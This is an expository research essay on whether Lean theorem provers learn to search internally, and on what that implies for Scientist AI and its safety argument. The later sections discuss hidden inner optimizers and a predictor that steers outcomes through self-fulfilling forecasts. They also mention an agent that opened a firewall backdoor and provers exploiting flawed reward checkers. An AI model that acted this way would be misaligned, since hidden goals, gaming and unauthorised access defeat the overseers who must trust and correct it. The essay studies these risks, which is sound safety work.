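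The log of a failed search contains no solution to learn from, but *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) repairs such logs so that they can be used. Its method finds the last position on the correct path that the search reached, inserts the next correct step there, discards what followed and lets the model continue searching. The correct step then appears within a search that resembles the model's own, where the model assigns it a higher probability than it would assign a clean solution.

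### Thoughts before each tactic

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Lean-STaR*, brought written reasoning into a prover that works one tactic at a time. (They are a different team from the one behind Goedel-Prover.) Before each tactic, the model writes a short thought in ordinary language. If s is the current goal, t the thought and a the tactic, the probability of the tactic is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_t \pi(t\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid t,s)$$

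The model samples one thought and then a tactic that suits it, so different thoughts can lead to different tactics at the same goal.

Human proofs in mathlib don't record such thoughts, so the researchers had GPT-4, a general language model from OpenAI, write them for about 52,000 proof steps. They showed GPT-4 the correct tactic and had it justify the choice without mentioning the tactic. Every thought in the training data therefore leads directly to a tactic that works, and the data contains no examples of backtracking. Many thoughts are also vague. In one printed proof that x = 13, the last thought is little more than a remark that the equation needs careful rearrangement, and `nlinarith` then proves the goal on its own.

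After this first training, Lin and colleagues ran expert iteration. The model attempted each theorem 32 times, and they trained it on the successful proofs and the accompanying thoughts. With the stronger of two base models, this method solved 45.4% of the miniF2F test problems at pass@32, compared with 43.0% for expert iteration without thoughts, a difference of about six problems. With the weaker base model, the scores after one round were 34.0% with thoughts and 30.7% without. Part of the gain may come from knowledge that GPT-4 put into the thoughts. The comparison also gives both methods the same number of attempts but not the same number of tokens, because thoughts make each attempt longer.

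The benefit of thoughts depends strongly on the number of attempts. In the table, the model with thoughts has also had two rounds of expert iteration, while the model without them has trained only on human proofs.

| Attempts per problem | Without thoughts | With thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| 8 | 27.0% | 30.7% |
| 32 | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| 64 | 30.3% | 36.1% |

The thoughts added less than one point when the model had only one attempt and almost six points when it had 64. If the model were searching in its thoughts, they should help most with a single attempt. Lin and colleagues believe that the thoughts make the attempts more varied. On this evidence, that is their main benefit, and an outside program still has to make many attempts and keep the one that succeeds.

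In each attempt, the model can propose up to 50 tactics. Lean runs them, and the outside program skips those that Lean rejects but never returns to an earlier goal. Replacing these separate attempts with best-first search raised the score of the model without thoughts from 29.5% to 30.7%, but lowered the score of the model with thoughts from 34.8% to 26.2%.

Tree search may still help a model that writes thoughts. The search program ranked goals by the average log-probability of the text that led to them, and Lin and colleagues suspect that this score is unreliable when the text includes thoughts. A fluent but useless thought can score higher than an unusual one that leads to a proof. A fairer test of tree search would use a critic that rates only the resulting goals.

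### Long reasoning before a whole proof

*Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) moves the exploration into a long text that the model writes before the proof. The developers started from Qwen2.5, a general language model with 72 billion parameters, and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning. HKUST's talk announcement, *Kimina-Prover*, says that the model writes full proofs without feedback from Lean and uses neither Monte Carlo tree search nor a value function. The model reached just over 80% on miniF2F, and the announcement says it was the first system to do so.

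In its written reasoning, the model can sketch a step, reconsider it and try another approach. It does this without seeing Lean's goals, so it may abandon a sound idea or persist with one that Lean would have rejected at once. Lean checks only the final proof. That check and the use of independent attempts are the only parts of the search that remain outside the model.

During training, the outputs grew longer as accuracy rose. This would be consistent with the model learning to search more, but training also improved everything else it does, including its first guesses. Longer text also does not necessarily contain more search. In Countdown, accuracy rose while the number of positions visited fell. To test whether the additional reasoning helps, one could stop the finished model's reasoning after 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, have it write the proof at that point, and check whether the score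 on the same problems rises with each extension.

Researchers remained interested in search outside the model after dropping tree search. *Kimina-Prover* (Wang, Unsal and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that adds test-time reinforcement learning search around the reasoning model.

Other reasoning provers concentrate on particular parts of the search. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses reinforcement learning to improve how the model breaks a theorem into subgoals. In a search tree, this means choosing a good tactic that leaves several goals, as `induction k` does. A model can do this well without ever abandoning a plan. The system also still relies on a large loop outside the model, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem on miniF2F.

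Goedel-Prover-V2 adds self-correction, which is closer to backtracking because the model goes back to what it has already written. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) uses Goedel-Prover-V2's models as the core of a larger proving system. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) applies learning from experience to undergraduate-level theorems.

For all of these systems, a correction counts as written search only if the model finds the mistake in its own reasoning. For example, it might write `rw h₀` and then work out that `rw` can't use an inequality. If Lean reports the error and a program passes the message back, the model has learned to repair proofs but still relies on Lean to find the mistake. Both can raise the solve rate by the same amount, but only written search makes the policy less dependent on outside help.

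### Agents that call Lean

A model run as an agent can call Lean while it works and use the result to choose its next attempt. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* names COPRA as the earliest published example. COPRA gave GPT-4 feedback from the proof assistant and a way to look up lemmas, without further training. In a comparison by Lin and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 11.9% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt, while COPRA solved 29.9% with a budget of 60. The larger budget accounts for part of that difference.

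*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT thesis from May 2026, tests more recent agents on verified code. Each of its 423 tasks specifies what a program should do, and the agent must write that program in Lean and prove that it meets the specification. The agent can search mathlib and chooses its own next step. With up to 50 model calls per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0%. Solve rates rose with the number of calls, so a larger search still helps even though the model now directs it.

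The thesis then adds an explicit tree in two ways, both with an agent controlling the branching. In one design, branches start from partial proofs, much as in ordinary tree search. In the other, they start from the full context of an earlier agent, so each branch also inherits the record of that agent's attempts and Lean's feedback. The full-context design solved a wider range of medium-difficulty tasks than the single agent and used fewer tokens, but the single agent did better on the hardest tasks.

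The thesis attributes this result to the value of uninterrupted work on the hardest tasks, where a tree might have been expected to help most. A single agent's record already contains failed attempts and changes of plan, so the agent is already searching, without a separate program to organize the search. However, with 95% of tasks solved, this benchmark leaves little room to measure what a tree could add. Results on program verification may also differ from results on competition mathematics.

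An agent's record would make good training text for expert iteration. Like a Countdown log, it shows attempts, failures and backtracking in their original order, but Lean computes the result of each step, so the record contains no goals the model imagined. *Compile to Compress* already trains on sequences of revisions in a similar way. A model trained on many such records might learn to predict Lean's output and so need fewer calls. Or it might learn to call Lean more often, because calling Lean usually helped in the successful records. The number of calls per solved problem would show which happened.

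Some systems also let the model judge its own proofs. In *MaxProof*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model, M3, to write proofs, verify them and repair them in response to criticism. An outside program keeps a population of candidate proofs, has M3 check, revise and rank them, and picks one through a tournament. With this procedure, M3 scored 35 of 42 points on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. M3 acts as both writer and critic, but the search has not moved entirely into the model because the program still maintains the population and runs the tournament.

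### Does the written reasoning guide the proof?

Written reasoning can read like a search without affecting the tactic that follows. In one of Lean-STaR's printed proofs, the thought contains a calculation error, yet the proof is correct because `nlinarith` redoes the calculation. The thought's general direction may have led the model to choose that tactic, or the model may have chosen it even without the thought.

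Researchers can test whether the written reasoning guides the model's choices by editing it. Suppose a model proving n + k ≤ m + k rejects transitivity in its reasoning and turns to induction. They could replace its objection with a claim that transitivity leaves only easy goals, remove the sentence about induction, and let the model continue. If it now uses transitivity, the written objection was guiding its choice. If it still uses induction, the decision came from somewhere else and the text had little effect on it.

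Another variant replaces all the written reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. If a model does equally well with filler, it is using the extra tokens as computing time, and the comparison of ideas happens in its layers. Written and hidden search can therefore occur together.

### What would count as evidence of hidden search

Hidden search leaves no text to edit, so the evidence has to come from activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. One useful tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the activations. To look for hidden search in the example, a researcher would take the activations from just before the network writes its first tactic and train a probe to predict a later step from them, such as the use of `k_ih` at the end of the induction.

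A successful probe would not be enough to show that the network searches internally. Most inductions end by using the induction hypothesis, so a probe could guess this step from the form of the theorem even if the network had not represented it. The probe would have to predict later steps better than the theorem's wording alone allows. Even if the network does represent later steps, they might not affect its choice of the current one. A model that writes whole proofs might represent later lines in advance only because it will soon have to write them.

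An intervention gives stronger evidence. If the network chooses `induction k` partly because it predicts that the remaining goals are provable, then changing its representation of those goals should make `induction k` less likely. If the probability stays the same, the network contains information about later steps but doesn't use it to choose the present one.

Even this would show only that the network looks ahead. Search also requires comparing the expected results of at least two tactics.

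### Steering a Lean prover

Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, changed the activations of three Lean provers while they worked. They started from Lean-STaR's data and formed pairs of prompts for the same proof step, one with a written thought and one without. They kept about 7,400 pairs in which the two prompts led to different valid tactics. At a chosen layer, they averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting vector u points from ordinary proof steps toward steps with informal reasoning. During a proof, they added it to the activations v of the same layer:

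$$v' = v + 0.8\,u$$

Steering did not change the network's weights. With 32 sampled attempts per miniF2F test problem, it raised InternLM2-7B's score from 28.7% to 32.4% and InternLM2.5-StepProver's from 48.2% to 66.4%. According to the paper, random vectors did not have this effect.

The size of the second gain is uncertain. Kirtania and Iyer report that InternLM2.5-StepProver solved 117 problems without steering, but the counts in their breakdown by proof length add up to 128. When they used two best-first searches per problem instead of sampling, the steered model solved 49.5% to 51.6%, depending on which layers they steered. Wu and colleagues had reported 52.6% for the same prover without steering, but with four searches per problem. On PutnamBench, steering added one problem to the six that the prover solved without it.

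The steering vector makes the model more inclined to reason in writing, and the steered models did write comments in ordinary language alongside their tactics. The vector is the same for every theorem, so it can't represent the next steps of any particular proof. The effect, whatever its exact size, is therefore not evidence of hidden search.

The lengths of the proofs are also evidence against an effect on look-ahead, which should help most when a proof has many steps. More than half of the additional proofs had fewer than five steps, and the number of proofs with more than 30 steps did not change. Steering the later layers worked slightly better than steering the earlier ones, by five problems.

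The study does show that such experiments are feasible. Computing the vectors took about one hour on an A100, and the changed model still produced valid proofs. Testing for search would require vectors that carry information about the particular theorem.

### Why predicting the length of a proof is not search

A network that searched internally would need some way to evaluate the goals it predicts. Trained critics suggest that networks can evaluate goals. *LeanProgress* (2025) trains a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict how many steps remain in a proof. The training data comes from proofs that ReProver found with best-first search. The proof of n + k ≤ m + k would supply four examples, with four steps remaining at the start, three after `induction k`, two after `exact h₀` and one after the rewriting step.

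The model receives the current state, and optionally the tactics so far, and outputs an estimate of how many steps remain. It could make a good estimate from simple features of the state, without working out which tactics to use. States with several goals usually need more steps than states with one, and a goal that exactly matches one of its hypotheses usually needs just one more step.

The training data also leaves out states that don't lead to a proof. The impossible goal n + k ≤ n never occurs on a successful path, so the model has no example of a goal for which every predicted proof length is wrong. It would probably predict a short proof, because many short inequalities of that form have one.

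An estimate rates a state that already exists. In a tree search, Lean produces the states, and the search program compares their ratings. To do this internally, the policy network would have to produce the resulting states itself and rate each one before choosing a tactic.

The same argument applies to networks that serve as both policy and critic, such as AlphaProof's and those of Polu and colleagues. Their shared weights contain what the network needs to rate a goal, but this doesn't mean that it rates the goals a tactic would leave when it proposes that tactic. A probe that reads the remaining proof length from the policy's activations would show that one component of search is present, but not that the network searches.

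### Look-ahead in a chess network

A network can learn to look ahead without being designed to. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modeled on AlphaZero. Even without the program's search, the network represented later moves in its preferred line, and interfering with those representations disrupted its choice of the present move. The study provides both kinds of evidence described above, a readable representation and a causal effect, but it carries over to provers only in part. Each square of the board has its own place in the network, so the researchers knew where to look for a later move, and they concentrated on positions with one clearly best line. A later tactic has no fixed place in a prover's activations, and it may contain a lemma name or an expression that the model has to invent. The chess result also concerns looking ahead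 along a good line and doesn't show that the network compares several lines and chooses among them.

### An experiment on a prover

No published study seems to have shown both that a Lean prover represents later proof steps and that changing this representation changes the tactic it chooses now. Testing this would require pairs of theorems that look alike but need different tactics because of what happens later in the proof. For example, in the proof of n + k ≤ m + k, transitivity leaves the impossible goal n + k ≤ n. If the theorem also assumes k = 0, that goal is easy to prove. But a policy can learn to react to k = 0 directly, so a real test would need pairs whose difference matters only two or three tactics later and has no familiar sign in the theorem's wording.

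With a large collection of such pairs, the experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Stop the network just before the word at which the candidate tactics diverge, here before `induction` or `transitivity`.
2. Train probes to read from the activations which goals each candidate would leave and whether those goals are provable. Test the probes on new theorems, and compare them with a small model that sees only the theorem's text.
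3. Take the part of the activations that represents the goals after transitivity, and replace it with the corresponding part from the twin theorem.
4. Measure how far the network's preference between the two tactics shifts.
5. Repeat the replacement with random vectors of the same size, and with representations of goals that have nothing to do with either tactic.

If p is the probability of a tactic before the replacement and p′ its probability afterward, the shift toward transitivity is

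$$\Delta = \log\frac{p'(\text{transitivity})}{p'(\text{induction})}-\log\frac{p(\text{transitivity})}{p(\text{induction})}$$

Suppose the network gives induction 80% and transitivity 10% before the replacement, and 45% each afterward. The ratio of transitivity to induction rises from 1/8 to 1, so Δ is log 8, or about 2.1. The replacement changed only the predicted result of transitivity, yet induction lost almost half of its probability. If the random and unrelated replacements have no such effect, the network must be comparing the predicted results of the two tactics.

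Other outcomes would suggest something less than search. If the probes do no better than the small model, there is no sign that the network looks ahead. If they do better but Δ stays near zero, the network represents later goals without using them for this choice. If the network reacts only to changes in the goals after induction, its preferred tactic, it looks ahead along one line, like the chess network, without comparing alternatives. A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one, because the network could store the relevant information in a form that simple probes can't read.

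Applying the same test to several checkpoints from one expert iteration run would show whether training increases hidden search. Raw solve rates can rise because the policy has learned which tactics usually suit which goals, in which case Δ would stay small. If Δ instead grows from round to round, and grows most on theorems for which the earliest checkpoint needed a long tree search, then the layers now do some of the comparing that the search program used to do.

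## What provers suggest about theory generators

A theory generator is a model that proposes explanations of data, ideally in proportion to how probable they are. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building one as part of Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without having goals of its own. Search hidden inside a theory generator's network could affect safety, because the designers would need to know what the network was searching for, whereas hidden search in a prover would be mainly of scientific interest.

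### What a theory generator produces

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories, which are sets of causally linked statements in ordinary or formal language. An inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates the probability of Y given X. Its estimate should average over many theories so that it reflects any disagreement among them.

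The world model's training target is the Bayesian posterior. For a theory T and data D, this is

$$P(T\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid T)\,P(T)}{Z}$$

Here P(D | T) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the theory is true, and P(T) is the prior, the theory's probability before any data. The prior is higher for shorter theories. If each extra bit of length halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less probable. Z is the sum of likelihood times prior over all theories, and there are far too many theories to compute it directly.

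Bengio and colleagues suggest generating theories with generative flow networks, which learn to generate objects in proportion to a score without knowing the sum of all scores in advance. They note that such methods have so far worked only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for fairly small networks. Training takes a lot of computation, but the network can then answer quickly, an approach called amortized inference. Expert iteration similarly uses search during training to reduce the search needed later. The design still allows extra computation at run time, which Bengio and colleagues compare to AlphaGo's tree search and to written reasoning.

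*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that divides the work between an Explainer, which proposes relevant statements, and a Predictor, which estimates their probabilities. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose several proof sketches. The Predictor would estimate how likely each sketch is to be correct and how likely the conjecture is to be true given that sketch, and the system would average the results. The paper sets out requirements and proofs but reports no working system.

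### Why its designers want no goals

According to the 2025 paper, dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goal-directedness, which is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning. Scientist AI should be intelligent, but its only actions are probability estimates. It should have no preferences about outcomes, partly because almost any goal would give a capable system reason to preserve itself and gain power. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. A guardrail with its own goals might approve harmful actions that served them.

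*Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, uses the term "implicit agency" for models that act as though they had goals of their own. Its example is an AI agent at Alibaba that connected to an outside address and in effect opened a backdoor in the company's firewall. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces the problem to training models to please their users, which teaches them to "care" about the effects of their answers.

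The 2026 design has two main defenses. First, when a text claims X, the dataset records that a certain source claimed X, and the Predictor has to infer whether X is true. The Predictor should then learn to explain people's goals and lies instead of imitating them. Second, training is consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it may reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The data stay fixed during a training run, and the observed effects of released answers can enter only the dataset of a later run. The Predictor may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers.

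### An argument in four premises

The evidence from provers bears on a particular worry about this design:

1. The generator trains on good theories that a search found.
2. Such training favors networks that reproduce the search's results cheaply.
3. On hard cases, the cheapest way to do this is to search internally.
4. Internal search toward a score can become hidden goal-directedness.

If all four premises hold, a generator could acquire goals that are not in its training objective. Bengio and colleagues discuss inner optimizers, which are search processes that arise inside a trained network, as an objection to their safety case.

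### Theories that a search found

Provers trained by expert iteration fit the first premise almost perfectly, but theory generators fit less well. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues stress that their network would learn from a score, without needing a dataset of good examples. The score also applies to bad theories, so the network can learn how rarely to generate them.

A network can learn the score only of theories that something has proposed, so this does not refute the premise. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The altimeter gives the height of any spot one visits, and regularities in the terrain may hint at where to go next, but there may always be a peak one has not visited. They would give the system existing human theories as starting points, so it would not miss those, but it could still miss better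 ones.

A search therefore still determines which theories the network learns about, and the score sets how often the network should generate each one, so the premise holds in this weaker form.

### Pressure to save work

Results from provers strongly support the claim that training a model on a search's results reduces the search needed to obtain them. After training, both Reaper-1 and HyperTree Proof Search needed much less search to do as well as before, and using minimal proofs kept detours out of the training data.

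However, the kind of work that training reduces depends on what it measures. Reaper-1's training counted only steps, so some of the work moved into longer tactics. A flow network's loss doesn't measure computation, and one pass through the network takes the same amount whether it applies a simple rule or compares several alternatives. Any pressure to economize must come from the network's limited size, because the same weights have to handle many cases.

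The 2025 paper describes a related bias toward theories that are easy to use. If a theory takes a great deal of computation to apply, the inference machine will tend to underestimate how well it fits the data. For large molecules, the system would therefore come to favor the approximations of chemistry over the equations of quantum physics, even though the equations are more accurate in principle. This bias explains little about how the network finds theories that are easy to use.

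Provers improve on held-out statements, so they do more than memorize search results. Memorizing may be the easiest way to reproduce those results, but it doesn't help with new theorems or new data. However, a network can generalize by learning good rules of thumb, so pressure to save work does not by itself favor internal search.

### Whether saving work means searching internally

The third premise has the least support from provers. Better proposals alone could explain their higher solve rates, and no published study seems to have demonstrated hidden search in a Lean prover. The best evidence for the premise is the look-ahead in the chess network, which concerned only a single line of play.

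The hardest cases are also where internal search is least able to replace a search program. AlphaProof's network has only a few dozen layers in which to compare tactics before each token, so it can hardly reproduce the largest searches used in training, which could call the whole network thousands of times. Internal search seems more plausible for problems of medium difficulty, where it helps to compare a few options a few steps ahead.

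The Scientist AI design also lets the network search through written intermediate statements. For a hard question, the Explainer can write them out and the Predictor can judge them one by one. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's nontechnical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues expect this to make goals harder to hide, because the reasoning has to pass through statements that people can inspect.

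But the explicit route doesn't remove the incentive to search internally. The Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer, and both kinds of answer target the same posterior. Training therefore pushes the fast, direct answer toward the slower one the Predictor would reach with the Explainer, just as an apprentice in expert iteration learns to match the expert. Training would reward comparing alternatives inside the network if that made the direct answer more accurate.

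### Proof search and ends in the world

Suppose that a prover searches internally. For n + k ≤ m + k, it predicts the goals that `induction k` and `transitivity n` would leave, and chooses `induction k` because it would leave the easier-looking goals. The network is then searching for a high score, but the score concerns only a formal statement, and the search ends when the proof is complete. Neither depends on who will read the proof or whether anyone will switch the prover off.

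This prover is goal-directed in the weak sense that a chess engine is, since it prefers a finished proof to an unfinished one. To pursue a goal in the world, the network would also have to predict how its outputs affect events outside the proof, prefer some of those events to others, and choose its outputs accordingly. The fourth premise depends on the step from the first kind of goal-directedness to the second, and none of the results on provers show that step.

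Provers do learn to exploit whatever the score rewards. For example, Goedel-Prover began to overuse `try` under GRPO. But such habits affect only the proof itself, and ordinary training can produce them without any internal search. The lack of evidence that provers pursue goals beyond the proof is only mildly reassuring, because the systems in these experiments could do little except write Lean code, and their task gave them no reason to model people.

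A theory generator would model people, institutions and the effects of its own forecasts, so it would have some of what it needs to pursue goals in the world. Whether it has an incentive to do so depends on how it is scored. Influencing the future can't improve its score if the score only measures how well a theory explains a fixed set of past data. But if the score also measures whether forecasts come true after their release, the system gains by making self-fulfilling forecasts.

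An example in the 2026 paper shows why accuracy alone would not prevent this. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. If the predictor publishes any probability between 25% and 75% for an upward move, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore announce 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above 5. Every forecast would be accurate, but together they would steer the number toward 5.

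Bengio and colleagues define consequence invariance in terms of symmetry. If two futures are equally likely in advance and differ only by a relabeling, the Predictor must treat them alike. In the example, any pull toward 5 from one side would require an equal pull toward −5 from the other, so the Predictor cannot steer toward 5 from both sides. But it can still steer toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be expressed in the Predictor's language.

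### What the safety bound leaves open

The symmetry condition applies to the training process, and a network might still develop an inner optimizer that this process never explicitly rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that a perfectly trained Predictor would equal the posterior, which has no preferences about outcomes. The danger lies in imperfect Predictors, and for these they prove a bound:

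$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, after a guardrail filters them, still raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit. Randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by training loss, and R_shell is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise the share of dangerous Predictors within a group.

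Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because a serious harm would require many errors. In one example, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 of its messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

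Errors would not be independent in a Predictor with an inner optimizer, because a single hidden preference could cause all 10,000 of them. If one Predictor in a million had such a preference, about one in a million would be dangerous, however many errors the harm required. R_shell could still be tiny, because a random network is very unlikely to contain a coherent preference of this kind. C_bad measures how much training raises the dangerous share, and it could be very large if training favors internal search and some internal searches have harmful aims.

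The reply is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points toward harmful aims, so it would favor them only by accident. This argument about C_bad is reasonable, but it is not a measurement, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity is directly computable in practice. They suggest looking for dangerous Predictors among many with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. They also leave open whether an inner optimizer could give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, which would limit the damage if the argument about C_bad were wrong.

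### No kernel for theories

Provers are also an imperfect analogy for theory generators because Lean can check a proof exactly. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that any proof of safety, by contrast, depends on a model of the world. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a theory's assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true.

A theory has only a score, and computing that score may require a trained network. In the 2025 design, the inference machine may have to estimate how well each theory explains the data. If it overrates a certain kind of theory, the world model will learn to generate more of that kind. The system of Lample and colleagues exploited a flawed checker in a similar way. Its proof of 2 = 3 was obviously wrong, but a wrong theory with a good score may look sensible.

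Fornasiere and colleagues compare their design to systems in which a powerful but untrusted prover has to convince a limited but trustworthy verifier. The hypothesis generator may be biased or misleading, as long as the estimator that judges the hypotheses is neutral. Lean's kernel similarly makes untrusted tactics safe to use. But unlike the kernel, which is a small fixed program that people can examine, the estimator is a large trained network. Its neutrality depends on the same argument about training that the guardrail was supposed to make less important.

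### Three theories and their weights

One valid proof is enough to prove a theorem, so a prover can discard all the others. A theory generator has to keep every plausible theory and give each the right weight. Suppose that patients recovered faster on a new drug and that three theories fit the data, with probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Doctors are considering a double dose. The chance of serious harm is 1% if A is true, 10% if B is true and 90% if C is true. Averaged over the three theories, the risk is

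$$0.5\times 0.01+0.3\times 0.10+0.2\times 0.90=21.5\%$$

The table compares this with what a generator would estimate after other kinds of training. In each case, the search initially draws theories at the correct rates.

| What the generator trains on | A | B | C | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every theory drawn | 50% | 30% | 20% | 21.5% |
| Every theory drawn, weighted again by its probability | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
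| The most probable of every four drawn | 93.8% | 6.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| The best theory found overall | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

Keeping only the best of four candidates for a single round almost eliminates the theory that predicts harm. Estimating the risk from only the best theory found lowers the estimate to 1%, less than a twentieth of the correct figure, even though the generator has correctly identified the most probable theory.

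Training on every theory drawn gives the right answer here only because the search drew them at the correct rates. A real search might find the three theories equally often, or find A a hundred times before it finds C. All three fit the data and would pass a yes-or-no check like Lean's, so the generator would learn the search's proportions rather than the correct ones.

### How a flow network learns the weights

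A generative flow network aims to learn to generate each theory with probability proportional to its score, the product of its likelihood and prior. Suppose the scores are 0.010 for A, 0.006 for B and 0.004 for C, so that their sum, Z, is 0.020. The generator writes each theory one statement at a time, and only A and B start with the same statement. Their scores total 0.016, so the generator should choose that statement first with probability 0.016/0.020, or 80%. It should then continue to A with probability 0.010/0.016, or 62.5%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 50%, which is A's share of the total score.

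A common way to train such a network is to minimize the trajectory balance loss. For a sequence of choices τ that ends in a theory with score R(τ), it is

$$\big(\log Z+\log P(\tau)-\log R(\tau)\big)^2$$

where P(τ) is the probability that the network makes these choices. The network learns its own estimate of Z along the way. The loss is zero for every theory exactly when each has probability R/Z. This simple form applies when there is only one way to write each theory. Otherwise the formula needs another term for the different routes.

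A flow network still depends on a good search because it can't assign the right weight to a theory that training never reaches. If training misses C, the network can settle on Z = 0.016, with 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B, and it then estimates the risk of the double dose at 4.4%. The training loss wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it is zero on both A and B. This is a numerical example of the altimeter problem.

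### Proof Flow

In *Proof Flow*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of training on a Lean prover. They started from ReProver, which writes one tactic at a time, and treated a proof as an object built from tactics. Different tactics can lead to the same goals, so the network would normally also have to learn the routes backward. To avoid this, they gave the model the theorem's initial state and all earlier tactics along with the current goals, so that each state has only one history.

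A finished proof has a reward of 1. An attempt that ends in a Lean error has a reward of at most e⁻¹⁵, or about three in ten million, and less if its tactics are long. An unfinished attempt without an error gets partial credit, based on how likely the original ReProver considers its tactics. (The printed formula adds up probabilities where it presumably means log-probabilities, since otherwise an unfinished attempt would earn more than a proof.)

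Proof Flow gives every finished proof the same reward, so sampling in proportion to reward means generating all of them equally often, elegant or clumsy. It therefore tests whether a prover can cover many proofs, but not whether it can learn unequal weights such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the theorem-proving experiments of Zombori and Indruck, equal probability for all known proofs was not the best training target.

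The model trained on 1,000 theorems from mathlib whose human proofs had at most three steps. Each batch contained the human proof and five attempts by the model. In the full method, about half of the updates reused stored attempts. The test used best-first search on 20 other theorems, with eight tactics per state and a 30-second limit.

| Training | Theorems proved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original ReProver | 4 |
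| Imitation of the human proofs | 9 |
| Flow network, full method | 9 |
| Flow network without stored attempts | 8 |
| Flow network without stored attempts or partial credit | 9 |

Flow training more than doubled the original score, but imitating the human proofs did just as well. The flow versions also trained on those proofs, which may account for most of their gain. Ho and colleagues report that in the runs without stored attempts, the model failed to produce syntactically correct tactics during the first half of training, so the human proofs must have been its only examples of success until then.

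The scores are rough. The researchers tested the models every 20 updates during runs of 2,000 updates and reported each run's best result, which inflates the scores of all the trained models. With only 20 theorems, a difference of one theorem is meaningless. Training with the full method was also unstable, and the version without stored attempts or partial credit peaked about two-thirds of the way through training and then got worse.

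The study did not measure how varied the proofs were, although variety is the main reason to use a flow network. The reported score requires only one proof per theorem, and the test used a search program, so the results don't show what the policy samples on its own. The experiment therefore leaves open whether flow training makes a prover sample proofs in the intended proportions.

Ho and colleagues planned to compare their method with ordinary reward-maximizing reinforcement learning, improve the model that gives partial credit, and possibly explore with Monte Carlo tree search. A direct test of whether the policy samples proofs in proportion to their reward would use theorems with several known proofs and reward those proofs differently, for example by length. Researchers could then draw thousands of proofs from the raw policy and compare how often each appears with its share of the total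 reward. They could also withhold some known proofs from training to see whether the network discovers them and samples them at the right rate. Lean would check every sample exactly, so any error in the proportions would have to come from the training, not a faulty score.
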